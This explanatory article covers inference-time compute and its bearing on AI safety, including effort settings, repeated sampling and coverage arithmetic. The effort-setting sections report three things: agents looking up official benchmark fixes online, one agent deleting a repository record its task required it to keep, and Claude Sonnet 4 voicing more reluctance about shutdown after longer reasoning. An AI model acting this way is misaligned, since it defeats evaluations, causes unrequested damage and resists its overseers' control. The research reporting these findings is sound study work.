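# Inference-time compute and AI safety: what changes when a model spends more computation on each answer

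## What it means to spend more computation on an answer

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation that an AI model uses to work on a question after its training is over. Users and developers can increase it without altering the model by letting the model reason at greater length, having it answer many times and keeping the best answer, searching through partial solutions, or setting several models to work on the same problem. This often makes the system markedly more capable. It also complicates AI safety, because what a model can do depends partly on how much someone will pay per answer, while developers testing a model before release and legislators deciding which models count as dangerous would like each model to have one level of ability.

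### Tokens and sampling

A large language model is a very long formula containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they don't change afterwards. To process a text, software first splits it into tokens, which average three quarters of a word in OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). The formula then assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the formula again on the longer text, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs.

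A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has assigned. Suppose that a few words into a proof, it gives 60% to a token that starts an argument by contradiction and 25% to one that starts an induction. Most runs will then argue by contradiction and some will use induction. Because each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, the runs soon have little in common, and the same model can get a question wrong in one run and right in the next. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but then a second attempt repeats the first.

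A language model produces each token in one pass, which takes nearly the same amount of arithmetic however hard the question is. A model that has to answer at once therefore gets a single pass to find the answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it gets another pass for every token it writes, and later passes can use the results already in the text. The reasoning may not appear in the text, though. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which language models used uninformative filler tokens for hidden computation, and model designs that loop internally without writing the extra steps down.

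### What training pays for and what inference pays for

Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants. The developer pays for training once, since models do not wear out, but inference costs money every time the model answers a question.

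Extra computation also has different effects in pretraining and at inference. Charlie Snell's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), describes pretraining as compressing vast amounts of data into a fast, reactive predictor, and extra inference as a long chain of deliberate steps on one question. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the choice to an employer's choice between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each task. The analogy is imperfect because an employee remembers the task afterwards, whereas the model's weights do not change. The model will therefore repeat the same computation when the next person asks, unless the developer saves the results and trains a later model on them.

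Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, because each of these parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). The active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, a 500-token chat reply takes about 10¹⁴, and a million tokens, or some 750,000 words, take about 2 × 10¹⁷.

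Training takes far more computation. The usual rule is 6 operations per parameter per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10²⁵ operations, which is also a legal threshold in the EU (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The same amount of computation could produce 50 million answers of a million tokens each. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

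A single answer takes little computation compared with training, but the total for all answers is substantial. Google recently reported traffic of 1.2 billion tokens per second, which Epoch AI says very likely includes input as well as output. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processed all those tokens, it would perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve hours, though the model used for search summaries is surely smaller.

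The 2-operations rule omits attention, the mechanism that lets the model use everything already in its context when it produces a new token. The computation attention requires for each token grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second from a large open model when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each has 128,000. Part of that fortyfold drop comes from processing the longer input before any output is produced. Still, because of attention, generating a million tokens in one chain takes more computation than generating a million tokens across a thousand short attempts.

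How far can inference stand in for training? Snell gave a small Google model extra inference-time compute and matched it, operation for operation, against a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The larger model costs 14 times as much per token both in training and in use, so what the small model saves on training it can spend on answers. If R is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of training tokens, the two rules above give the small model a budget per question of

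14 + (3 × 13) / R

times its normal one. With R at 0.1 that is about 400 times; with R at 10 it is about 18. Extra inference generally won on easier questions or when R was low. On harder questions, or under a heavy load of use, the larger model was the better buy. No budget makes up for what a model never learned, and Snell's own conclusion is that broad improvement still needs more pretraining.

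### Serial and parallel compute

Longer reasoning is serial because the model extends one attempt, and each step can build on or correct the one before. Making more attempts is parallel because many copies of the model can answer the same question at the same time. In the simplest version, best-of-N, a scorer keeps the highest-rated of N answers. Tree search combines the two by building a solution step by step, trying several next steps at each point and pursuing the promising ones. Teams of models can work in parallel and have one model merge their answers, or work serially by passing drafts back and forth.

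In practice, parallel attempts finish much sooner than a single chain with the same total number of tokens. At 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumed users would tolerate, a chain of a million tokens takes about eight hours. A thousand attempts of a thousand tokens each, run side by side, take about half a minute. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls parallel methods quicker but less efficient in their use of compute.

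The efficiency claim holds only for some tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used tasks in which a model has to carry out many steps in order. At each turn, Gemma 3, a small Google model, generated many short answers and voted among them, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would have. Voting barely improved on a single answer and fell far short of the chain of thought. On programming problems, the result depends on the benchmark. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared two versions of one Qwen model, one that reasons first and one that answers directly. On one benchmark, eight direct attempts came within 0.2 percentage points of one reasoned attempt, using less than half the time and energy. On another, the single reasoned attempt scored 1.3 points higher and was also faster.

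Spending compute serially can also work worse than spending it in parallel. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did better with independent attempts than with successive attempts where they could see their earlier ones, mainly because the successive attempts explored fewer different solutions. Snell got the best results on easy questions by spending the whole budget on revisions, and on hard questions by splitting it between revisions and fresh starts. These results are roughly what we would expect if serial compute helps when each step depends on the last, and parallel compute helps when there are several possible approaches and the difficulty is finding one that works.

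### Verifiers

Generating a hundred answers is of little use without a way to choose one. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right. The best verifiers are nearly infallible, such as proof checkers, which accept or reject formal proofs. Unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output, are reliable for the cases they cover. Most questions have no such check, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to score answers, or another language model as a judge.

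Voting needs no judge, because it treats agreement among a model's answers as a sign of correctness. It raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but Brown says such gains flatten out before 100 samples. They flatten because, when a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more samples only make that answer more likely to win.

A verifier also cannot select a right answer that is missing from the candidates, a limit that Niu and colleagues stress. If the reward model is flawed, generating more candidates can even do harm, because it becomes more likely that one of them scores highly for bad reasons and that best-of-N selects it. This is largely why the most striking results of parallel compute come from mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked easily and strictly.

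### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Charts of inference-time compute usually put the score on the vertical axis and the compute on a logarithmic horizontal one, where equal distances stand for equal multiples: 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A straight line on such a chart means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. Say a model scores 40% with 10,000 tokens per question and gains 10 points per tenfold increase. It reaches 50% at 100,000 tokens, 60% at a million and 70% at ten million. The first ten points cost 90,000 extra tokens and the last ten cost nine million.

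Ord wrote the Forethought essay because many readers were taking these straight lines for healthy, steady progress, when they show compute rising exponentially. Running a model thousands of times and keeping any correct answer gives much the same straight line between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line isn't evidence of a clever method. The line must flatten as scores approach 100%, and the full curve is S-shaped. Two models can be compared only where their curves cover the same range of compute. Ord gives OpenAI's o3 model as a cautionary example. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, its high setting used more than 1,000 times the compute of its predecessor's low setting, a gap of three gridlines on the chart. A better model may reach the same scores with a constant fraction of the compute, which shifts the curve left, but Ord is more impressed by a steeper curve or a higher ceiling.

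The expensive end of the curve also previews what will later be affordable, which is the more useful way to read it for safety. Ord estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so a result that is a thousand times too expensive today becomes affordable in five years. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a ten-thousandfold fall for which the slide offers no data. Even at Ord's slower rate, a result that only a rich laboratory can buy now will be widely affordable fairly soon.

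### From o1 to the expectations of January 2025

Chess and Go programs had long gained strength from computation during play. The subject became prominent for language models on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising with training compute in one chart and with test-time compute in another. Brown wrote the same day that o1 "thinks for seconds" and that the aim was hours, days, even weeks (quoted in *o1*, 2024, an online dossier on the model). According to the 2026 slides, scaffolds, the software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, now run for days or weeks.

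In January 2025 Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a short post on what the shift to inference-time compute would mean for safety. Kidd thought it was weakly good news for two main reasons, one of which was cost. A familiar worry was that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be too expensive if a single task cost about $3,000, Kidd's figure for o3's most expensive setting on ARC-AGI. The figure was probably too low, because Ord (2025) noticed in April that the published estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200 per task, which implied about $30,000 for the more expensive one. But Kidd also estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years. A reply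 to the post added that developers could train cheaper successors on the expensive model's answers.

Kidd's other reason for hope was that overseers can read more of a model's reasoning if more of it happens in written words. Kidd knew that a chain of thought is not always a faithful account of that reasoning, and made the hope conditional on developers avoiding reasoning that does not use language at all. Since OpenAI was hiding o1's raw reasoning from users, outsiders might not be able to tell if a developer had started using such reasoning.

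Kidd was less sure about the rest. Smaller models that need heavy inference would be easier to steal, but a thief would need a great many chips to do much with them. Kidd at first found more reinforcement learning mildly reassuring, assuming it would reward sound reasoning steps and not just right answers. Kidd later withdrew that view in an edit and counted more reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as bad for safety.

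## Longer reasoning in one chain: from o1 to the effort settings of 2026

The simplest way to spend compute serially is to have a model write more before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that this can help a great deal without further training. The researchers put solved problems before each new question, either with only the answers or with the steps as well. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples with only answers, the model replied 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 is 3 and that 3 + 6 is 9. On GSM8K, a large set of similar school problems, the examples with steps raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57%. Small models gained nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but wrong.

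The extra passes that come with written steps also add depth. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below, so a model with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 sequential stages in a single pass. Each new token goes back into the bottom layer, carrying a result that took all 80 layers to compute. The blog post *Test-time-scaling is equal to model-scaling in two ways* (2024) describes this as lossy repetition of the model's layers. The loss is large because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

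Extra passes alone did not help in Wei's experiments. When a model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, it did about as well as with no working at all, because the dots contained no intermediate results to build on. (Later experiments, as mentioned above, did get some use out of filler tokens.)

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Prompted chains were short because the models imitated short examples, and they seldom revisited mistakes. OpenAI's o1 learned through practice to reason at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 about four months later, and according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, it came with details of the training recipe.

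The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as those of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to one question. A program scores only the final answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these gaps. Over many questions, this strengthens any habit that appears more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, such as rechecking a step or abandoning an approach that has stalled.

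DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, this way without first training it on worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16% to 71%, and its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. The solutions also mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower accuracy. Rewarding the final answer does not encourage readable working, which matters for monitoring a model by reading its reasoning.

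All this practice cost much less than pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that it took about 2 trillion tokens of reasoning, 6 × 10²³ operations and $1 million, or a fifth of the cost of pretraining the underlying model. The rules of thumb from the previous section (2 operations per active parameter to write a token and 6 to learn from it) give the same operation count.

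OpenAI disclosed less about o1. The LessWrong post *Scaling inference* notes that in the test-time chart from the model's launch, AIME accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The scores are for single attempts, so the gain came from longer reasoning rather than from picking the best of many answers. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute a given accuracy required.

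Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a comparison between GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o3, which reasons first. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The comparison can't separate the effect of o3's training from the effect of the extra tokens it generates when it answers.

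### From budget forcing to effort settings

A reasoning model stops thinking when it produces a special marker, and then it writes its answer. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that simple software can make the model stop earlier or later. They first trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning written by a Google model. To shorten the reasoning, their software inserted the marker once the reasoning budget had run out, which forced the model to answer based on its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the software replaced the marker with "Wait", and the model would often recheck its work.

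This method, called budget forcing, raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a difference of two of the test's thirty questions. The gains then levelled off, and removing the marker too many times made the model repeat itself in loops. Still, researchers could use s1's method as an easy way to vary how long a model reasons while keeping everything else the same.

Developers now sell that choice as a setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family comes in three sizes, each with five or six levels of reasoning effort, usually with names such as low, medium, high, extra high and max. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the different mechanisms behind these levels in five model families. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget, much as s1 does. OpenAI's gpt-oss learned in training to respond to an effort keyword in its instructions.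 DeepSeek trained specialist models under different length penalties and then distilled them into V4, which learned from their outputs. Kimi K3 lost reward in training whenever it exceeded a token budget for the problem, and on agent tasks that budget covered what it wrote to its tools as well as its reasoning.

The fifth model, Inkling, takes effort as a number and was penalised for every token during reinforcement learning. Such a penalty teaches a model when to stop. In a made-up example, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and each thousand tokens reduces the reward by 0.01 at low effort and 0.001 at high effort. Another 10,000 tokens would then reduce it by 0.1 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. If those tokens raised the chance of a right answer by five percentage points, they would add 0.05 to the expected reward before the penalty, so the training favours stopping at low effort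 and continuing at high effort.

Researchers outside the big laboratories have been working on the same problem. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open recipe for distinct effort modes like those of gpt-oss. *E1* trains a model to follow a relative effort setting, because users would need to know how hard a problem is before they could choose a number of tokens. At full effort, an E1 model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

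Rewards of this kind optimize average performance. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in the published recipes ensures that a model at high effort will solve every problem it solves at low effort.

### Gains past the training budget

However a developer builds the setting, the model has been trained only up to some length of reasoning. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two cases of what happens beyond that length, using a model that never spent more than 100,000 reasoning tokens on a task in training. In the first case, more tokens improve the model's answers up to 100,000 and make no difference after that. In the second, its answers keep improving at a million tokens, or even a billion. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation. The term also covers other methods that a model learns in training,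 such as working in a team of agents, where extrapolation means improving with more agents than were used in training.

Tillman measures extrapolation from a 99th percentile weighted by compute: N is the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks using N or less. This prevents a single unusually large task from setting the baseline. If training consisted of a million tasks of 10¹⁷ operations each and one task of 10²¹, the largest task would be 10,000 times the size of the others but take up just under 1% of the total. N would therefore stay at 10¹⁷, which is about half a million tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model would have learned very little from the one large task, so good performance at 10²¹ operations should still count as extrapolation.

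Tillman then describes the degree of extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If extra compute helps until a task has used 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. The slope compares progress beyond N with the earlier trend. First fit a curve f to the scores at or below N and extend it. The slope at some larger amount of compute C is the number p for which

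actual score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and the extended curve predicts 70% at ten times N. If the model actually scores 65%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope p is 0.5. The slope is 1 if the old trend continues and 0 if the extra compute adds nothing. Tillman expects the slope to fall at very large budgets, but suspects that many ceilings are a thousand to a million times N, or don't exist.

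In Tillman's reading of the evidence, o1 and R1 belonged to the first case, and developers began to master the second only within the last twelve months, perhaps only in some fields. *e3* (Setlur and colleagues, 2025) supports the first half of that history, reporting that most reasoning models of the time improved little when given more tokens than the largest budget used in their training. A partial remedy was to train models to use a long budget for exploring, which means generating an idea, checking it, and refining it or testing another before committing to an answer.

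The second half is harder to establish. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that scores flatten past some number of tokens in every release period, but that the largest useful budget has grown over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise finds that newer models are better at using extra compute. These trends would appear if models had started to extrapolate, but also if developers had simply trained with longer budgets. Outsiders can't tell which, because laboratories don't publish how much compute each training task used.

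The answer matters for testing. If a model stops improving at N, its developer can see its best performance by testing it up to N. If it keeps improving up to a thousand times N, nobody may have paid to run it at its strongest. Tillman thinks models are most likely to keep improving at high levels of compute in fields where they can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is also a field where developers look for dangerous abilities.

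### What higher effort buys and loses

All this assumes that more compute helps, or at worst does nothing. Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Together AI and Cornell tested that assumption one task at a time. They ran each of eight models at all of its effort settings on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed. AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, need a single reply per question. In Terminal-Bench, agents work at a command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair real software.

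Higher effort usually solved more tasks in total, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it solved a net 16 more questions, yet it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89 between high and extra high effort, because it lost eight tasks and gained five.

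These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents had only one run per task at each setting and their results vary from run to run. If a model succeeded on each of 89 tasks 80% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort, higher effort would be better on every task, yet single runs would show about seven tasks lost and sixteen gained. When Sun and colleagues compared four runs per task on another benchmark, reversals appeared about as often as chance would produce. The study therefore shows that higher effort improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it, but it does not show that thinking longer makes a model worse at particular agent tasks.

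The increase in cost is much clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The number of calls to the model rose from about 15 to 28, and each call processed a longer history. Across all the models and benchmarks, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest on tasks where the choice of setting did not change the result. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

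Higher effort can also make an agent more likely to look up the answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's version history could contain the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high. The researchers then removed the history and restricted network access. The model still tried to find the answer online on 68% of tasks at extra high effort, and its success rate fell from 77% to 59%. So a good part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning came from looking up the official repair. Using an available repair may be sensible in ordinary work, but the benchmark was meant to measure whether the model could write one.

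The agents also checked their work more often at higher effort, including on tasks they failed. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to clean up a software repository. GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the test required it to preserve. A model can check its work thoroughly against its own understanding of the task and still miss a condition that someone else cares about.

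Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only when an outside check reports a failure. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% at 17% lower cost. The comparison slightly favors the method, which allows a second attempt while the fixed setting does not. The method also needs a reliable check. Models that had to choose their own effort level from the task description did no better overall than random choice.

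Other benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the value of effort depends heavily on the model. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), where agents analyse company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, gaining between 1.9 and 11.5 points from high to extra high. Several other models scored slightly lower above medium effort, though the drops were within the margin of error. One possible reason is that longer reasoning fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. All 65 runs that ran out of room came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had a shorter window than the other models.

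*CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out a physical mechanism from images. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol on 200 questions from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. The authors suggest that longer reasoning may bring in more details of an image without ensuring that the model reads them correctly, so that a misreading carries into later steps. In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents played the video game League of Legends in real time, and no model completed more tasks at high effort than at low. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 at low effort and six at high. Delay is a likely cause, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

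### Whether more thinking is safer

The studies so far mostly measured whether a model got the right answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning does harm, and they included questions about how models would behave. They compared reasoning lengths in two ways. First, they asked for more or less reasoning through the prompt or the effort setting. Second, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning. The second method guards against the possibility that the request itself changes the answer, although long reasoning may also be a sign that the model was already struggling with the question.

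Some of the test questions were very easy apart from a distraction. In one, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that one is a Red Delicious, and you have to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is two. Claude models became more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant number as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distraction better, but when a puzzle looked familiar they tended to apply a known solution that didn't fit. On another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some relied less on hours of study, the sensible factor, and more on factors that had little to do with grades. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

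The result most relevant to safety came from a questionnaire about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. In short answers it tended to deny having any interest in the matter, while in longer ones it was more likely to express reluctance. Most of the other models showed no such clear trend, and nobody observed Claude resisting an actual shutdown, so the result doesn't show that reasoning gives models a survival instinct. But Claude's stated attitude depended on how long it had reasoned, so a developer who asked only for short answers would have got a more reassuring picture.

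Thinking longer can make a model safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. It often reduces errors in arithmetic or planning, and it may reduce some kinds of misuse, though that needs separate evidence. But greater effort also makes a model more capable on average, including at harmful tasks. Agents at higher effort also take more actions, each of which can do damage, and search more for shortcuts. An evaluation at medium effort is therefore poor evidence about the same model at maximum effort, where it may behave more or less safely. A developer who sells six settings needs to know how the model behaves at each of them and, if compute extrapolation is real, at budgets well beyond those used in training.

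## Sampling many answers and choosing one: the repeated-sampling experiments of 2024

In July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model gains from many separate attempts at a problem. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) The title alludes to the infinite monkey theorem, which says that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type any given text. A language model similarly gives nearly every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve nearly any problem. The practical value of repeated attempts depends on how many are needed and whether anyone can find the right answer among the wrong ones.

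The researchers measured coverage and precision separately. Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. Precision is how often a selection method picks a correct attempt when there is at least one to pick.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The experiments used five sets of problems. GSM8K has school-level mathematics questions with short final answers, and MATH has harder ones. A third set requires formal proofs in the language of Lean, a proof checker. CodeContests has programming competition problems with hidden test cases. SWE-bench Lite has real bug reports from GitHub, and the model has to edit the software until the project's tests pass.

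On the first four sets, two Llama 3 models from Meta made 10,000 attempts at every problem. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per problem, and each attempt was a full session of reading and editing files. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, without access to the other attempts, so the attempts differed only because of random sampling.

DeepSeek's coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% in a single attempt. Some very weak models gained even more proportionally. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But no Pythia model solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, probably because their training data contained little code.

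Repeated sampling with one model could also cost less than a single attempt with another. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

These are coverage figures, so they assume perfect selection. The 56% figure counts an issue as solved if any of 250 attempts passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug seldom has such tests, because people usually write them along with the fix. For 11.3% of the issues, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, though Brown and colleagues got similar results without those issues.

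On the mathematics sets, a model could also get a short answer right by luck. The researchers read 105 of the smaller Llama model's GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in 96, so luck explains few of that model's correct answers on GSM8K. They did not check Pythia-160M's solutions this way, and luck may explain more of its 57%.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and because the attempts are independent, it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

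coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. If the model solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts on average, it needs 10,000 attempts to reach a 63% chance.

Nobody knows p exactly, so Brown and colleagues estimated coverage by counting right answers among the attempts. If a model gets one of ten attempts right, half of all possible groups of five attempts include the right one, so its estimated coverage at five attempts is 50%. Putting the observed rate, p = 0.1, into the formula would give 41%, but that method underestimates coverage on average. In general, with c right answers among n attempts, the estimated coverage at k attempts is 1 minus the fraction of all possible groups of k that contain only wrong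 answers.

The formula leaves a puzzle about whole benchmarks. On a single problem, the chance of still having no right answer shrinks exponentially, so every further hundred attempts cut it by the same factor. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. They tend to follow a power law, in which it takes a *tenfold* increase in attempts to cut the share of unsolved problems by the same factor again. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of difficulty. A made-up benchmark with equal numbers of three kinds of problem shows how it comes about:

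| Attempts | Coverage where p = 10% | Coverage where p = 1% | Coverage where p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each kind of problem goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved as the number of samples grows by a factor of about a hundred. Because the kinds do this one after another, the average climbs steadily and comes close to the straight line on a logarithmic axis that Ord described.

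With only three kinds of problem, the average soon reaches 100%. A power law lasts only if the set includes ever harder problems. After N attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose success rate per attempt, p, is below about 1/N. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), and so is the share still unsolved. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(N + 1). When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

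Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a density near zero produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, the power law requires such a density. In Brown's data for the Pythia models, success on single problems did improve exponentially, and the success rates did have the required tail. The same held for most models in data on repeated attempts to get past safeguards. Researchers can also use the spread of success rates on single attempts to predict the curve at large N. In tests on synthetic data, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling than fitting a line to the curve.

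Training also changes how difficulty is spread across problems. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which more training data reduces the share of hard problems. The success rate then rises faster with repeated attempts, though the problems' inherent difficulty limits how much faster. In this model, it is best to train until that limit is near and then use further compute for repeated attempts.

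Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found that developers who know a model will answer each question many times should train a much smaller model than usual, on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. If it holds for large models, developers will have a reason to build small models that use a lot of inference compute, which Kidd thought would be easier to steal.

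### Choosing by vote or by score

With a reliable checker, the share of problems solved equals coverage. If one of 10,000 proofs is valid, Lean can identify it. GSM8K and MATH have no such checker for someone who doesn't already know the answer, so Brown and colleagues tried three common substitutes: majority voting (also called self-consistency), picking the answer a reward model scores highest (best-of-N), and a vote weighted by those scores.

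None of the three selection methods came close to matching the coverage. As the number of samples per MATH problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three methods had levelled off by around 100 samples, though the paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred. With 10,000 samples, there were more than half of the problems for which the model had produced a correct answer but the best method did not select it.

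Voting levels off because it picks the model's most common answer. A right answer that turns up in 20% of attempts will win a large vote if every mistake is rarer, but it will lose to a mistake that turns up in 35%. As N grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, while coverage approaches the much larger share on which the model can produce the right answer at all. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it can't choose between essays.

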